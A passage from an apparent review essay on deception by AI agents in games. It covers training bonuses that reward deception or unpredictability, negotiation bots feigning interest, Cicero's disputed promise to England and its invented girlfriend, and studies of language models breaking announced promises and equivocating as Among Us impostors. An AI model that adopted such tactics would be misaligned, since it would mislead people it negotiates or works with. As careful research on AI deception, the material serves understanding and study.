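The action is half as likely from a red soldier as it is overall, so the observer's suspicion should halve, from 20 to 10 per cent. If we call this ratio ρ, the bonus is −log ρ, or about 0.69 here. An action that is more typical of red than of the others has a ρ above 1 and earns a penalty. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* proposes the same quantity, −log ρ, as a measure of deception.

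To calculate the bonus, red has to estimate what blue thinks red can see. Shooting east looks very suspicious if blue knows that the general is there and that red can see him, but much less so if blue doesn't know where he is. Aitchison and colleagues trained red's estimates on the other agents' actual predictions, whereas a seller has no direct access to what buyers are thinking.

Four sets of agents trained with the bonus and four without it. Blue players gave players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when facing red players with the bonus, and 0.707 when facing red players without it. A blue player that ignored everything it saw and used only the size of each team would have scored 0.659. The deceptive red players appear to have left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing, but the uncertainty ranges for 0.617 and 0.707 both include 0.659.

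The bonus did less to help red win. Red scores 10 for killing the general, −10 if blue rescues him and 5 if time runs out. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21 with the bonus. If every game ended in one of these three ways, red avoided defeat in about 6 to 9 per cent of games without the bonus and 14 to 19 per cent with it. The improvement appeared only at the end of training, and red still lost most games.

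Without the bonus, red didn't learn to deceive, although hiding its role seems an obvious way to get near the general. The researchers suggest that deception was worth less to red than they had expected, or that an effective deceptive strategy was too hard to find. The neutral green player did become deceptive without any bonus. They guess that red's habit of posing as green made blue hostile to anyone who looked green, so green had to hide its own role to survive.

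Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, trained an agent to reach one real destination while hiding it among several fake ones. At each step, the agent discards moves that don't make enough progress towards the real destination. It then picks the remaining move that would leave an observer most uncertain about which destination is real, as measured by entropy. With two possible destinations, entropy is 1 bit if the observer thinks they are equally likely and about 0.47 bits if the observer is 90 per cent sure of one.

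An earlier version of this method learned honest routes to each destination separately. When it had to learn from experience, without a model of its surroundings, it did badly because it had hardly practised the winding paths in between. Lewis and Miller instead let the agent practise the deceptive paths. Its routes were about 1.1 times as long as the shortest possible, compared with 1.6 times for the earlier version.

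The agents also faced a pirate that guesses the destination and tries to get there first. On grid maps, the pirate caught an honest agent 64.5 per cent of the time, the newer deceptive agent 54.0 per cent and the earlier version 79.5 per cent. The earlier version did worse than the honest agent because its deception made it too slow. The newer agent also sometimes lost by deceiving. Some detours made the pirate less sure of the real destination without changing which one it thought most likely, so it kept going the right way while the agent wasted time. In other cases the pirate believed in a fake destination that lay on the way to the real one.

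Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, took this line of work further by penalising an agent for being predictable. After each game, a simple model learns to predict the agent's moves from part of the record and then tries to predict the rest. If A is the share it gets right and R is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the agent's reward is proportional to

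(1 − λ)R + λ(1 − 2A),

where λ sets how much unpredictability counts. With λ at 0.5, a win with 90 per cent of moves predictable scores 0.1, while a win with 50 per cent predictable scores 0.5. (The full reward also favours finishing early.)

In one game studied by Shymanski and colleagues, a minnow has to cross an arena without being caught by a shark. The minnow trained with λ at 0.5 had the best balance of winning and unpredictability. In one crossing it swam briefly towards the shark and then curved away, which they compare to baiting a predator. Adding random noise to an ordinary minnow's moves didn't make it as hard to predict, so the trained minnow's unpredictability wasn't just erratic swimming. Agents trained with larger values of λ tended to win less.

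It is doubtful whether the minnow deceived the shark, however. The shark steers towards the minnow's current position and does not predict where the minnow will go next, so it has no belief that the minnow could falsify. The opponent in the other game uses the agent's recent moves to guess where to put obstacles, so it is a more plausible target of deception. Both opponents followed fixed rules, and the researchers leave open how these agents would do against opponents that learn.

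### Is a permitted bluff a lie?

It seems unfair to call Pluribus a liar for bluffing, because poker players agree to a game that allows it and a bet doesn't assert anything. Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* also describes the program's bluffs as a strategy rather than lies. Brown told the magazine that the aim is to be unpredictable.

This is a good reason not to call a bluff a lie or think the bluffer has done anything wrong, but the opponent may still have been deceived. Carson's definition of deception makes no exception for victims who agreed to the risk. On Sobel's definition, a bluff is deceptive if the bettor would have given the opponent a more accurate idea of their hand by checking. As in the war game, an opponent who knows exactly how often Pluribus bluffs can still misjudge a particular hand and fold a better one.

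The objection also depends on agreed rules. The robots had none, so those that followed the blue light away from the food had not consented to being misled.

Lewis and Miller defend their agents differently. They distinguish deception about the outside world from deception about the agent's own aims, and argue that hiding one's aims can be a legitimate form of privacy. A traveller who hides her destination from a pirate seems to be in the right. The distinction wouldn't excuse the bidding agent, because how long the factory takes to fill an order is a fact about the outside world.

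Consent matters more for predicting what these systems would do outside games. Regret minimisation adds up payoffs without a separate measure of whether a move is fair. If the same method trained an agent to maximise profit in a market where false claims went unpunished, the training would not discourage such claims. Brown and Sandholm expect their techniques to be useful well beyond games, including in negotiation, finance and pricing, where people hide information from each other. Some bluffs in those fields are normal and others are fraud, but training would distinguish between them only if the reward or the available actions did.

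But this would require training a new agent. Libratus can only bet, call, check or fold, so we can't infer from its bluffing whether it would overstate a delivery date. Training on these games also didn't always produce deception when it might have helped, as the red soldiers showed. By 2026, many of the agents people use are language models, which carry what they have learned from one task to the next, so a habit of bluffing in one task might spread to others.

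### Negotiators that pretended to want a hat

*Deal or No Deal?* (2017) was an early step from agents that only made moves in games to agents that also used language. Mike Lewis and colleagues trained bots to bargain in English. Two bots had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each had its own private values for the items, and its reward depended only on the value of its share. The bots first learned to imitate several thousand human negotiations and then practised with reinforcement learning.

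Some of the trained bots feigned interest in items they didn't value so that they could concede them later. Suppose a bot values two balls at five points each and a hat at nothing. If it asks for only the balls, its partner may insist on splitting them. If it also asks for the hat and then gives it up, the partner may think it has won a concession and hand over both balls, which gives the bot ten points instead of five.

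The researchers found this tactic by reading conversations, and they presented it as deceit that the bots had learned without anyone designing it. They had rewarded the bots only for the value of the deal, not for deception itself. But the bots may not have discovered the tactic themselves. People feign interest when they haggle, so the human negotiations may well have contained it, and the reward may only have made it more common. The training partner was also a fixed copy that couldn't learn to see through the tactic. The researchers had tried letting both bots learn, but the bots' language drifted away from English.

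Asking for an unwanted hat is closer to lying than a poker bet is, because a bot that writes "I'd really like the hat" has made a false statement about what it wants, while a bet doesn't state what cards the player holds. Experienced hagglers might discount such a claim, as buyers discount puffery, but negotiators haven't agreed to any rule that they should.

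## Cicero and human players in Diplomacy

Mike Lewis, who worked on the bots that pretended to want a hat, later helped build Cicero, an AI agent for the board game Diplomacy, as part of a large team at Meta. In 2022 Cicero negotiated in English with people who didn't know it was an AI. Its designers tried to make it honest, and researchers still disagree about how far they succeeded.

### Promises that nobody enforces

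In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in 1901 and move armies and fleets around a map with 34 supply centres. Anyone who holds 18 wins outright. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that a player makes little progress without a neighbour's help. If two units try to enter the same region, the one with more support from other units gets in, and if their support is equal, usually neither moves.

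Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. If Austria promises to support an Italian advance, Italy has to send its army before it knows whether the support will come. Austria may instead march into the region the army just left. The rules don't punish this, so the only penalty comes from the other players, who may remember it next turn.

People lie in fewer messages than the game's reputation suggests. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues (2020) asked players in twelve games to label their own messages as truthful or not. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, count 842 lies among the 17,289 messages in those games, just under 5 per cent. Players write so many messages that this still amounts to about ten lies per player per game.

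Strong players seem to lie less than beginners. According to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, beginners lie because they lack the skill to plan far ahead, while experts gain more from alliances that allow complicated joint plans. Vice gives this as the reason Cicero's designers chose honesty.

### How Cicero chose its moves and its words

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), combined a planner that chooses moves with a language model that writes messages. During each turn, Cicero repeated the same steps:

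1. It predicted every other player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chose the moves that would serve it best against those predictions, along with moves it would like its conversation partner to make. The researchers call these planned moves intents.
3. The language model wrote possible messages to fit the intents.
4. Filters discarded messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intents or gave too much away.
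5. Whenever Cicero sent or received a message, it planned again. At the end of the turn it played its latest plan.

Cicero predicted other players' moves without trying to label their messages as true or false. It assumed that people act partly as humans usually do after a similar conversation and partly in their own interest. If England promised to withdraw but would gain a lot by staying, Cicero gave the promise less weight.

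Its own promises had a similarly limited influence on its moves. Cicero chose the moves *a* with the highest value of

u(*a*) + 0.003 × log τ(*a*),

where u is the score it expected and τ is the probability that a human would make those moves after the same conversations. Suppose humans who had made a certain promise would keep it 90 per cent of the time and break it 10 per cent. Keeping it then earns a bonus of 0.003 × log 9, or about 0.007. If u runs from 0 to 1, as the score does in Cicero's message filter, Cicero would break the promise to gain one percentage point of the final score. This bonus is the nearest thing it had to a person's reluctance to lie, and it rewards typical behaviour rather than honesty.

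Most of the effort to make Cicero honest went into its messages. The language model learned from about 40,000 human games, in which a player about to attack Belgium might well deny it. The researchers paired each message with the moves it implied, as predicted by another model, because pairing it with the sender's actual moves would have taught the language model to make the same false denials. They trained the other model on data from which they had removed the 5 per cent of turns that looked most dishonest, judged by how likely someone was to complain about a lie on the next turn.

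Cicero also chose a single set of moves for itself before writing to anyone, so that its words would match its actions. One filter then removed messages that made those moves seem less likely.

Another filter helped Cicero keep its plans secret and stopped it from announcing an attack to the victim. When the choice of words mattered enough, Cicero compared eight possible messages by how the recipient would probably respond, and discarded the three that were worst for its own plan. The design discouraged false statements about Cicero's current plan but allowed misleading omissions. Noam Brown, one of its designers, acknowledged in Screenshot's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* that Cicero would sometimes "strategically leave out information".

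### Forty games in an online league

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and won a tournament with 21 participants.

The researchers didn't tell opponents during these games that they were playing an AI. In earlier trials without conversation, some people had tried to identify the bot to attack it. In the league, one player voiced a suspicion after a game, but nobody did during play.

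Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta AI presented this honesty as one of the agent's strengths. The league results show that an agent can do very well at Diplomacy without its designers training it to lie, but not whether honesty helped, because no less honest version of Cicero played for comparison.

### Did Cicero plan to betray England?

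Park and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded in *AI Deception* that Cicero was "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if any power moved there. Once England accepted the promise, Cicero told Germany that the attack could begin.

The Cicero team, posting on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, had already written that the agent sometimes changes its mind but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Lewis gave the same defence in tweets that appear in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind can't explain the England case, because Cicero planned the attack before it made the promise.

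For the promise to have been true when Cicero made it, Cicero must have changed its plan twice, dropping the attack after writing to Germany and taking it up again after writing to England. This is possible because Cicero replanned after every message. Bakhtin and colleagues describe another position in which Cicero, again as France, offers England a truce, then withdraws its fleet if England agrees and attacks if England replies with hostility. But in the disputed game, both changes would have had to happen exactly when they helped Cicero mislead England.

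Another explanation doesn't depend on such a coincidence. The planner chose Cicero's moves only for the current turn. For later turns, the language model used a guess about what a human would do, and the filter that compared messages with plans checked only the current turn. If the promise to defend England was about a later turn, it could have passed every check without being part of any plan. Cicero would then have written what human players tend to write in that position, rather than reporting a plan or devising a lie.

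The promise may also have simply been an error. In test games with an early version, 20 of 1,013 messages contradicted Cicero's plan, and the filter caught 65 per cent of those. At that rate, roughly one contradictory message per league game would have got through.

Park and colleagues' strongest claim is that Cicero planned in advance to build a fake alliance. The claim fits Cicero's design poorly if the alliance was meant to benefit Cicero in a later turn, because Cicero did not model how its messages would affect relationships over a game. Within a single turn, though, it could choose a message because the recipient would probably respond by leaving a territory undefended.

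The transcripts record Cicero's messages and moves, but not what it intended at each moment. Meta's defence of the message to England would fail if a log showed that Cicero already planned to attack when it sent the message, but would hold if Cicero planned to defend England at that point.

Even then, England would have been badly misled. Once Cicero had returned to its plan to attack, warning England would have made the attack less likely to work, so the secrecy filter would have tended to discard any warning. An agent can therefore always tell the truth about its current plans and still profit from promises it no longer means to keep. England loses the same territory regardless, but whether this counts as deception depends on whether the definition requires intent.

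Park and colleagues' other examples vary in strength. As France, Cicero agreed with England to keep troops out of an area, but soon proposed to Germany a joint attack on England. A single change of plan could explain this. As Austria, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, and told Russia's player that it had expected Russia to betray it. That explanation is weak evidence of why it attacked, because the intents passed to the language model contained only moves, not the reasons for them.

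In another game, Cicero stopped responding for ten minutes because of a technical fault. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Brown and colleagues had noticed that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life, because human players often chat about theirs, and they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. The girlfriend was probably one of these inventions. The planner could not represent excuses, so it could not have chosen this one to earn trust. But the reply was false and helped Cicero pass as human, which its designers wanted.

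### Players who knew about the bot

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often Cicero misled people, using 24 new games with more than 200 hours of human play. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. The humans knew that at least one opponent was an AI.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It would have won about 14 by chance, because it occupied 59 per cent of the places. For every power, it finished with more supply centres on average than humans playing the same power.

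The researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks. They counted persuasion as successful if a player then made a move that someone had suggested and that wasn't in the original plan. To find broken commitments, they used a program that translated messages into moves and compared them with the moves the sender made.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a detected broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that worked |
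|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero is less deceptive and less persuasive than people. The persuasion result is clearer than the deception result. Cicero wrote about twice as many messages per game as a human did, which lowers its rate of broken commitments per message. Per player, Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments a game and humans about 1.4. The program used to detect broken commitments was also unreliable, since about half of the cases it flagged weren't broken commitments and it missed 29 per cent of the real ones. Meta had also tried to stop Cicero from lying, so a low rate wouldn't show that it was unable to deceive.

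People were poor at spotting lies here too. Players marked 45 of their messages to other humans as lies, and the recipients caught five. Recipients suspected 7 per cent of all messages from humans, so they would have caught about three by guessing at random at that rate. They suspected Cicero's messages twice as often, although Cicero broke commitments in a smaller share of its messages than humans did.

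The human players also lied more to Cicero than to each other. About 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero were lies (273 in total), compared with 2 per cent of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people thought Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge. If so, people who are fairly honest with each other may lie more to an agent that can't or won't retaliate.

To find out how much talking helped Cicero, the researchers also ran 180 games, each between seven copies of it. Three copies could send messages and four could not. Of the three, some sent normal messages, some could only discuss moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best kind of communication gained only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Playing France rather than Russia gained 2.8. Talk may matter more with humans, who respond to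 it differently, but these games support the view that Cicero won mainly by choosing good moves.

Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, that Cicero repeats things Diplomacy players have said before and that its words don't reflect what it is doing. In Meta's own test, however, two Diplomacy experts on the Cicero team judged unfiltered messages in 126 situations and found 93 per cent consistent with Cicero's plan. If May is even partly right, Cicero's false promises result more from a loose connection between its words and plans than from cunning.

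### Offers that are too good to be true

If people can't detect lies from the wording of a message, they might do better by asking what the sender would gain from lying. Wongkamjan and colleagues built a detector that does this with Cicero's own estimates of how good each position is. It calculates three quantities for every proposal:

- The bait is what the target gains by following the proposal if the sender keeps its word.
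- The switch is what the target loses, after following the proposal, if the sender breaks its word.
- The edge is what the sender gains when the target follows the proposal and the sender carries out its own plan instead.

Suppose France asks England to move a fleet away from the coast and promises not to attack. England expects 12 per cent of the final score if the fleet stays and 15 per cent if it moves and France keeps the promise, so the bait is 3 points. If the fleet moves and France attacks, England expects only 6 per cent, so the switch is 9 points. France expects 16 per cent from attacking if the fleet stays and 21 per cent if it moves, so the edge is 5 points. A classifier combines these numbers with the text of the message.

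The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from Peskov and colleagues' games, 80 of which were lies. It detected 19 of the lies and wrongly flagged one honest player, who as Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept their word. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, detected more than half of the lies but flagged 45.5 per cent of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies. The model was small even by the standards of the time, so the comparison is little evidence of what a stronger one could do.

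Two thirds of the lies the detector missed contained no explicit proposal about moves, so it had nothing to calculate. The detector also needs an excellent estimate of what every outcome is worth to both sides. A buyer who is promised delivery in three weeks rarely knows what the seller would gain by breaking the promise.

### Language models without special training

Cicero learned from tens of thousands of human games. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, instead gave general-purpose language models a written description of the board and let them play without extra training. The model under test always played France, usually against six copies of a small model.

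A test of reliability used GPT-4o to identify France's promises in eight games for each of four models, and then to check them against France's next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 per cent, with the other two models in between. These are shares of promises, so they can't be compared directly with Cicero's much lower figures, which are shares of all messages, most of which contain no promise.

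All four models broke most of their promises to join an attack or support another player's unit, and kept most of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues think this may show that the models understand which promises would limit them most. But promises to do nothing are also the easiest to keep. The game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid, and the models had particular trouble with support orders. Because the judge, GPT-4o, counted a failure to act as a broken promise, some of these betrayals may have been failed attempts to help. The researchers checked its judgements only against other runs of GPT-4o, which agreed moderately well but could share the same mistakes.

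In a separate experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile neighbours using an assigned method. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The model lied on instruction, and a single small model, Mistral Small, played all six neighbours, so the result mainly shows that one language model can easily fool another.

Conversation may also restrain some models. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even as its army grew. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 when negotiation was allowed, but did clearly better when Duffy and colleagues removed all communication. They suggest that good relationships had made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies, though they didn't test this directly.

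## Language-model agents in games of promises and hidden roles

Researchers can't tell from transcripts alone whether Cicero meant its promise to England. They can avoid this problem by asking an agent to write down its plan before it speaks. One team has done this with general-purpose language models, and others have compared what such models say with what they then do. These experiments show how models behave when a prompt gives them a reason to mislead. They can't show a model learning to deceive through reward, because none of the models were trained on the games.

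### Promises the models never made

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six well-known games with three to five players. The prompt told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked what it would do, so the models never made any promises themselves. The researchers used every possible combination of announcements so that all the models faced the same choices. They counted a lie whenever a model's action differed from its assigned announcement, and report that the models lied in 56.6 per cent of cases on average.

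Some of these lies are hard to object to. In one game, three players can each take up to five fish from a lake, but if they take more than nine in total, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. Suppose the prompt tells a model that it announced two fish and that the others announced four each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and the lake collapses. If the model takes one fish instead, everyone keeps their catch, but the model has lied.

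The average lie rate of 56.6 per cent means that the models kept to their assigned announcements a little more often than if they had ignored them. A model that ignored its announcement would still match it sometimes by chance, so it would "lie" in 50 per cent of cases in the three games with two options and 83 per cent in the three games with six, or 66.7 per cent overall. GPT-5-mini scored exactly 66.7 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 68.2 per cent, and Qwen3-30B the lowest, at 29.4 per cent.

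In the Diner's Dilemma, friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while the cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. At a table of five, a diner who switches to the expensive dish adds $6 to the bill but pays only $1.20 of it, for an extra $5 of enjoyment. Each diner therefore does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order. But if all five order it, each comes out $2 ahead, compared with $3 if they all order the cheap one.

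Five of the nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, ordered the expensive dish every time they were assigned to announce the cheap one. Llama 3.3 70B ordered the cheap dish every time it was assigned to announce the expensive one, which cost it money and helped the others.

The researchers used another model, GPT-5.1, to classify the short explanations that the models gave for 20,428 broken announcements. About half never mentioned the announcement. About 16 per cent either described the choice in terms such as lying or defecting, or reasoned about it strategically. GPT-5-mini left the announcement out of 83 per cent of its explanations, compared with 19 per cent for Qwen3-235B. The researchers conclude that the main problem is unreflective pursuit of payoffs rather than deliberate deception. That seems fair for a model that treats an announcement it didn't write as irrelevant.

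### Planning, announcing and acting

In a second study, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the models write their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played the same six games in groups of five. Each round had four steps:

1. Each player privately wrote down what it intended to do, what it would announce, and how it would react to the others.
2. The players made their announcements in turn, and each could see the earlier ones.
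3. After seeing all the announcements, each player privately chose its action.
4. The players saw what everyone had done and earned, and rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5. The next round's planning prompt included these ratings.

Each game lasted ten rounds. The researchers ran each of 126 combinations of game, models and speaking order 20 times, which gave about 126,000 observations, each of one player in one round.

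A player breaks its announcement if its final action differs from it. To separate planned from unplanned cases, the study defines a premeditation rate:

premeditation rate = broken announcements that already contradicted the private plan / all broken announcements.

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke its announcement in 96.7 per cent of observations. In 96.6 per cent of observations the announcement had also contradicted its plan, so its premeditation rate was 99.9 per cent. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where somebody has to give up $1 or everyone loses $5, it broke 29.2 per cent of its announcements, but its premeditation rate was only 4.5 per cent. When it broke an announcement in this game, it had usually announced its real plan and then changed course after hearing the others. A player who hears that somebody else will volunteer has a good reason to back out, so many of these cases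 look more like a change of mind than a lie.

(With only two options, a player that breaks an announcement contradicting its plan must be following the plan. With six options, it could do a third thing. The researchers say that they exclude such cases, although their formula as written would count them.)

| Game | Main conflict | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
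| Diner's Dilemma | Everyone shares the cost of an expensive order | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Going out is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | The lake collapses if the group overfishes | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | One player must pay or all lose | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | Players can share a pool without paying in | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
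| Weakest Link | Effort beyond the lowest player's is wasted | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

These are the shares of announcements that players broke when everyone in the group was the same model. No model was honest or dishonest in every game. The rates were lowest overall in Weakest Link, where players do best if they all make the maximum effort and no player gains by misleading the others about its effort. This fits the theory of cheap talk, in which messages that are free to send can be honest when the players' interests are close. Claude always kept its word in this game and earned the maximum of $5 in every round.

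In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, every Claude player announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. In the second round, only 6 per cent broke their announcements, and the rate then stayed between 12 and 28 per cent. But the players' earnings stayed at about $2, so they were still ordering the expensive dish and now usually announcing it. GPT-5.2 players kept falsely announcing the cheap dish for all ten rounds, although they rated their trust in each other at barely more than 1 out of 5. By then the false announcements probably fooled nobody, which makes them an example of what Sobel calls lying without deception.

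In the Public Goods game, honesty sometimes came with cooperation. Each player has five tokens and can put some into a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and shares equally. Over the ten rounds, the share of Claude players who broke their announcements fell from 100 to 8 per cent. Their average earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which means average contributions rose from nothing to about two tokens. GPT-5.2 players became honest too, but ended up openly contributing almost nothing. The researchers think the models may have been adapting to what they saw, but acknowledge that the prompts could simply have triggered simple habits.

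### When broken promises do no harm

Llama players broke 98.4 per cent of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, slightly more than GPT-5.2 players did, but earned $2.99 each, compared with $2 for GPT-5.2 players. They announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They would have earned just as much if they had announced their orders truthfully. They rated their trust in each other at 1.07 out of 5, even though almost everyone ordered the cheap dish, which was best for the group.

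This is hard to call deception under Bond and Robinson's definition, because it isn't clear how a Llama player benefits from making others expect a bigger bill. A simple count of broken promises treats it the same as promising to keep the bill down and then ordering an expensive dish.

In the El Farol Bar game, false announcements were associated with a worse result. Each player who goes to the bar earns $10 if fewer than half of the players go, and loses $5 otherwise. Staying at home earns nothing. Llama players broke 98.6 per cent of their announcements and earned almost exactly zero, so nearly all of them must have announced that they were going and then stayed at home. Perhaps they were trying to discourage each other from going. Two of the five players could have earned $10 each by going, but hardly anyone went.

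### Mixing models

Different models then played the Diner's Dilemma together. A lone player always announced first. This table gives average earnings per round.

| Players in the minority | Players in the majority | Minority's earnings | Majority's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama | Four GPT-5.2 | $0.82 | $2.37 |
| One Llama | Four Claude | $0.02 | $2.62 |
| One GPT-5.2 | Four Llama | $4.15 | $2.60 |
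| One Claude | Four Llama | $5.99 | $1.95 |
| One Claude | Four GPT-5.2 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Two Llama | Three GPT-5.2 | $4.38 | $1.53 |
| Two Llama | Three Claude | $0.64 | $3.34 |

A lone Llama did badly, and did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments and adjusts to them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding and order the expensive dish anyway. The researchers warn that a company combining agents from several developers can't assume that an announcement means the same thing to all of them.

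Diners at the same table pay equal shares of the bill, so anyone who orders the expensive dish earns exactly $5 more than anyone who orders the cheap one. Claude players earned $2.60 more than the lone Llama, which means they ordered the expensive dish 52 percentage points more often. The figures are consistent with Claude always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering it about half the time.

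The same calculation makes the researchers' explanation less convincing. When two Llamas played with three GPT-5.2 players, the Llamas ordered the expensive dish more often, by 57 percentage points, and came out well ahead. In all-Llama groups, every player ordered the cheap dish even after the others had announced the expensive one, which players wouldn't do if they took announcements as commitments. The results support the warning to companies better than they support any single account of how Llama treats promises. The gaps were also much smaller in some games, such as Weakest Link, where one player's cooperation doesn't simply give money to the others.

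### Impostors who stay vague

In *Among Us*, a few players are secretly impostors, who win by killing enough of the other players, called crewmates. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting the impostors out. Unlike the red soldier in Rescue the General, an impostor has to talk its way out of suspicion. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games with four to eight players, all copies of Llama 3.2.

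Google's Gemini sorted the deceptive statements into three kinds from interpersonal deception theory, after its labels matched human judgements on 86 per cent of a sample of 50 statements. Falsification is stating something false, concealment is leaving out something relevant, and equivocation is misleading by being vague. An impostor who has just killed someone in Electrical is falsifying if it says it was in Medbay the whole time, and equivocating if it says it was near Storage but didn't really see what happened.

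Equivocation made up 91.2 per cent of the statements, falsification 2.2 per cent and concealment 0.7 per cent, and Gemini couldn't classify the rest. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training penalises outright falsehoods but not vagueness, which it may even reward. This is plausible, but they didn't compare Llama 3.2 with a version that had no safety training. Equivocation was also the most common category among crewmates, who had nothing to hide, so it probably includes a lot of ordinary vagueness. The low figure for concealment is also misleading. An impostor that proposes checking Electrical together is hiding its role, but a label on each statement doesn't capture this.

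The number of deceptive statements did not reliably predict who won, and the number of impostors mattered much more. The odds ratio for equivocation was 1.00, meaning one more vague statement left the odds of winning unchanged. This suggests that more evasive talk brought no further advantage, at least for this model. It doesn't show that deception was useless, because every impostor kept its role secret and the researchers had no openly declared impostors to compare them with.

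Evasive statements were more common in games where the group voted out more players. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to social pressure. A simpler explanation is that players vote after a meeting in which everyone speaks, so games with more votes contain more statements of every kind.

These results also provide little evidence about deception that arises from incentives alone. The prompt didn't tell impostors to lie, but it assigned them a role whose aims include avoiding detection, which is close to telling them to lie.

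### Threats that never arrive

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had permission to lie with agents that didn't. Twenty copies of GPT-5-mini each ran a small economy with industry and an army, and all drew on the same natural resources. If these ran out, everyone lost. Each turn, an agent could attack a neighbour and declare whom it would attack next, if anyone.

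Without permission to lie, 44 per cent of declarations didn't match what the agent did on the next turn. When the prompt said that lying was allowed, this rose to 65 per cent. The researchers distinguish three kinds of mismatch:

- A bluff is a threat to attack that the agent doesn't carry out.
- A diversion is a threat against one neighbour followed by an attack on another.
- A backstab is a promise of peace followed by an attack.

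Permission to lie doubled diversions from 17 to 34 per cent of declarations. Backstabs stayed between about 0.4 and 2 per cent.

The 44 per cent is weak evidence of lying. An agent might intend to attack a neighbour, then find a turn later that the neighbour had built a bigger army or that another player was an easier target. The study has no private plans to compare with the declarations, so it cannot separate such cases from lies. The low rate of backstabs is also hard to interpret, because it is a share of all declarations rather than of promises of peace. If only 5 per cent of declarations promised peace, a backstab rate of 2 per cent would mean that agents broke 40 per cent of those promises.

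The effect of permission is more convincing, since a change of mind should be about as common in both conditions. GPT-5-mini misleads more when told it is allowed to, which is closer to instructed deception than to deception driven only by incentives.

The declarations affected the game even though so many were false. Without them, the shared resources ran out in 40 per cent of runs, compared with 7 per cent with them. But attacks became slightly more common, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65 to 35 per cent. (The researchers had also misled the agents by telling them that they could restore the shared resources, which was impossible.)

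### Are the models playing a part?

One objection is that the models are only playing a part that the prompt suggests. In both promise-breaking studies, the prompt describes a strategic game in which the model must make a strategic decision to maximise its outcome. In the second, the planning prompt asks separately what the model will do and what it will say, and a later prompt asks for its "ACTUAL action". Textbooks and internet forums contain many discussions of these games in which clever players cheat. A model trained on them may write what such a player would write, which would be weak evidence of how it would behave when negotiating a delivery date.

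In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) raise a broader version of this worry about research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a system isn't supposed to have. They compare this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and people who study scheming should avoid the same mistakes. A model's private plan to fool its friends over dinner reads so much like a human schemer's that it is easy to attribute too many human traits to the model.

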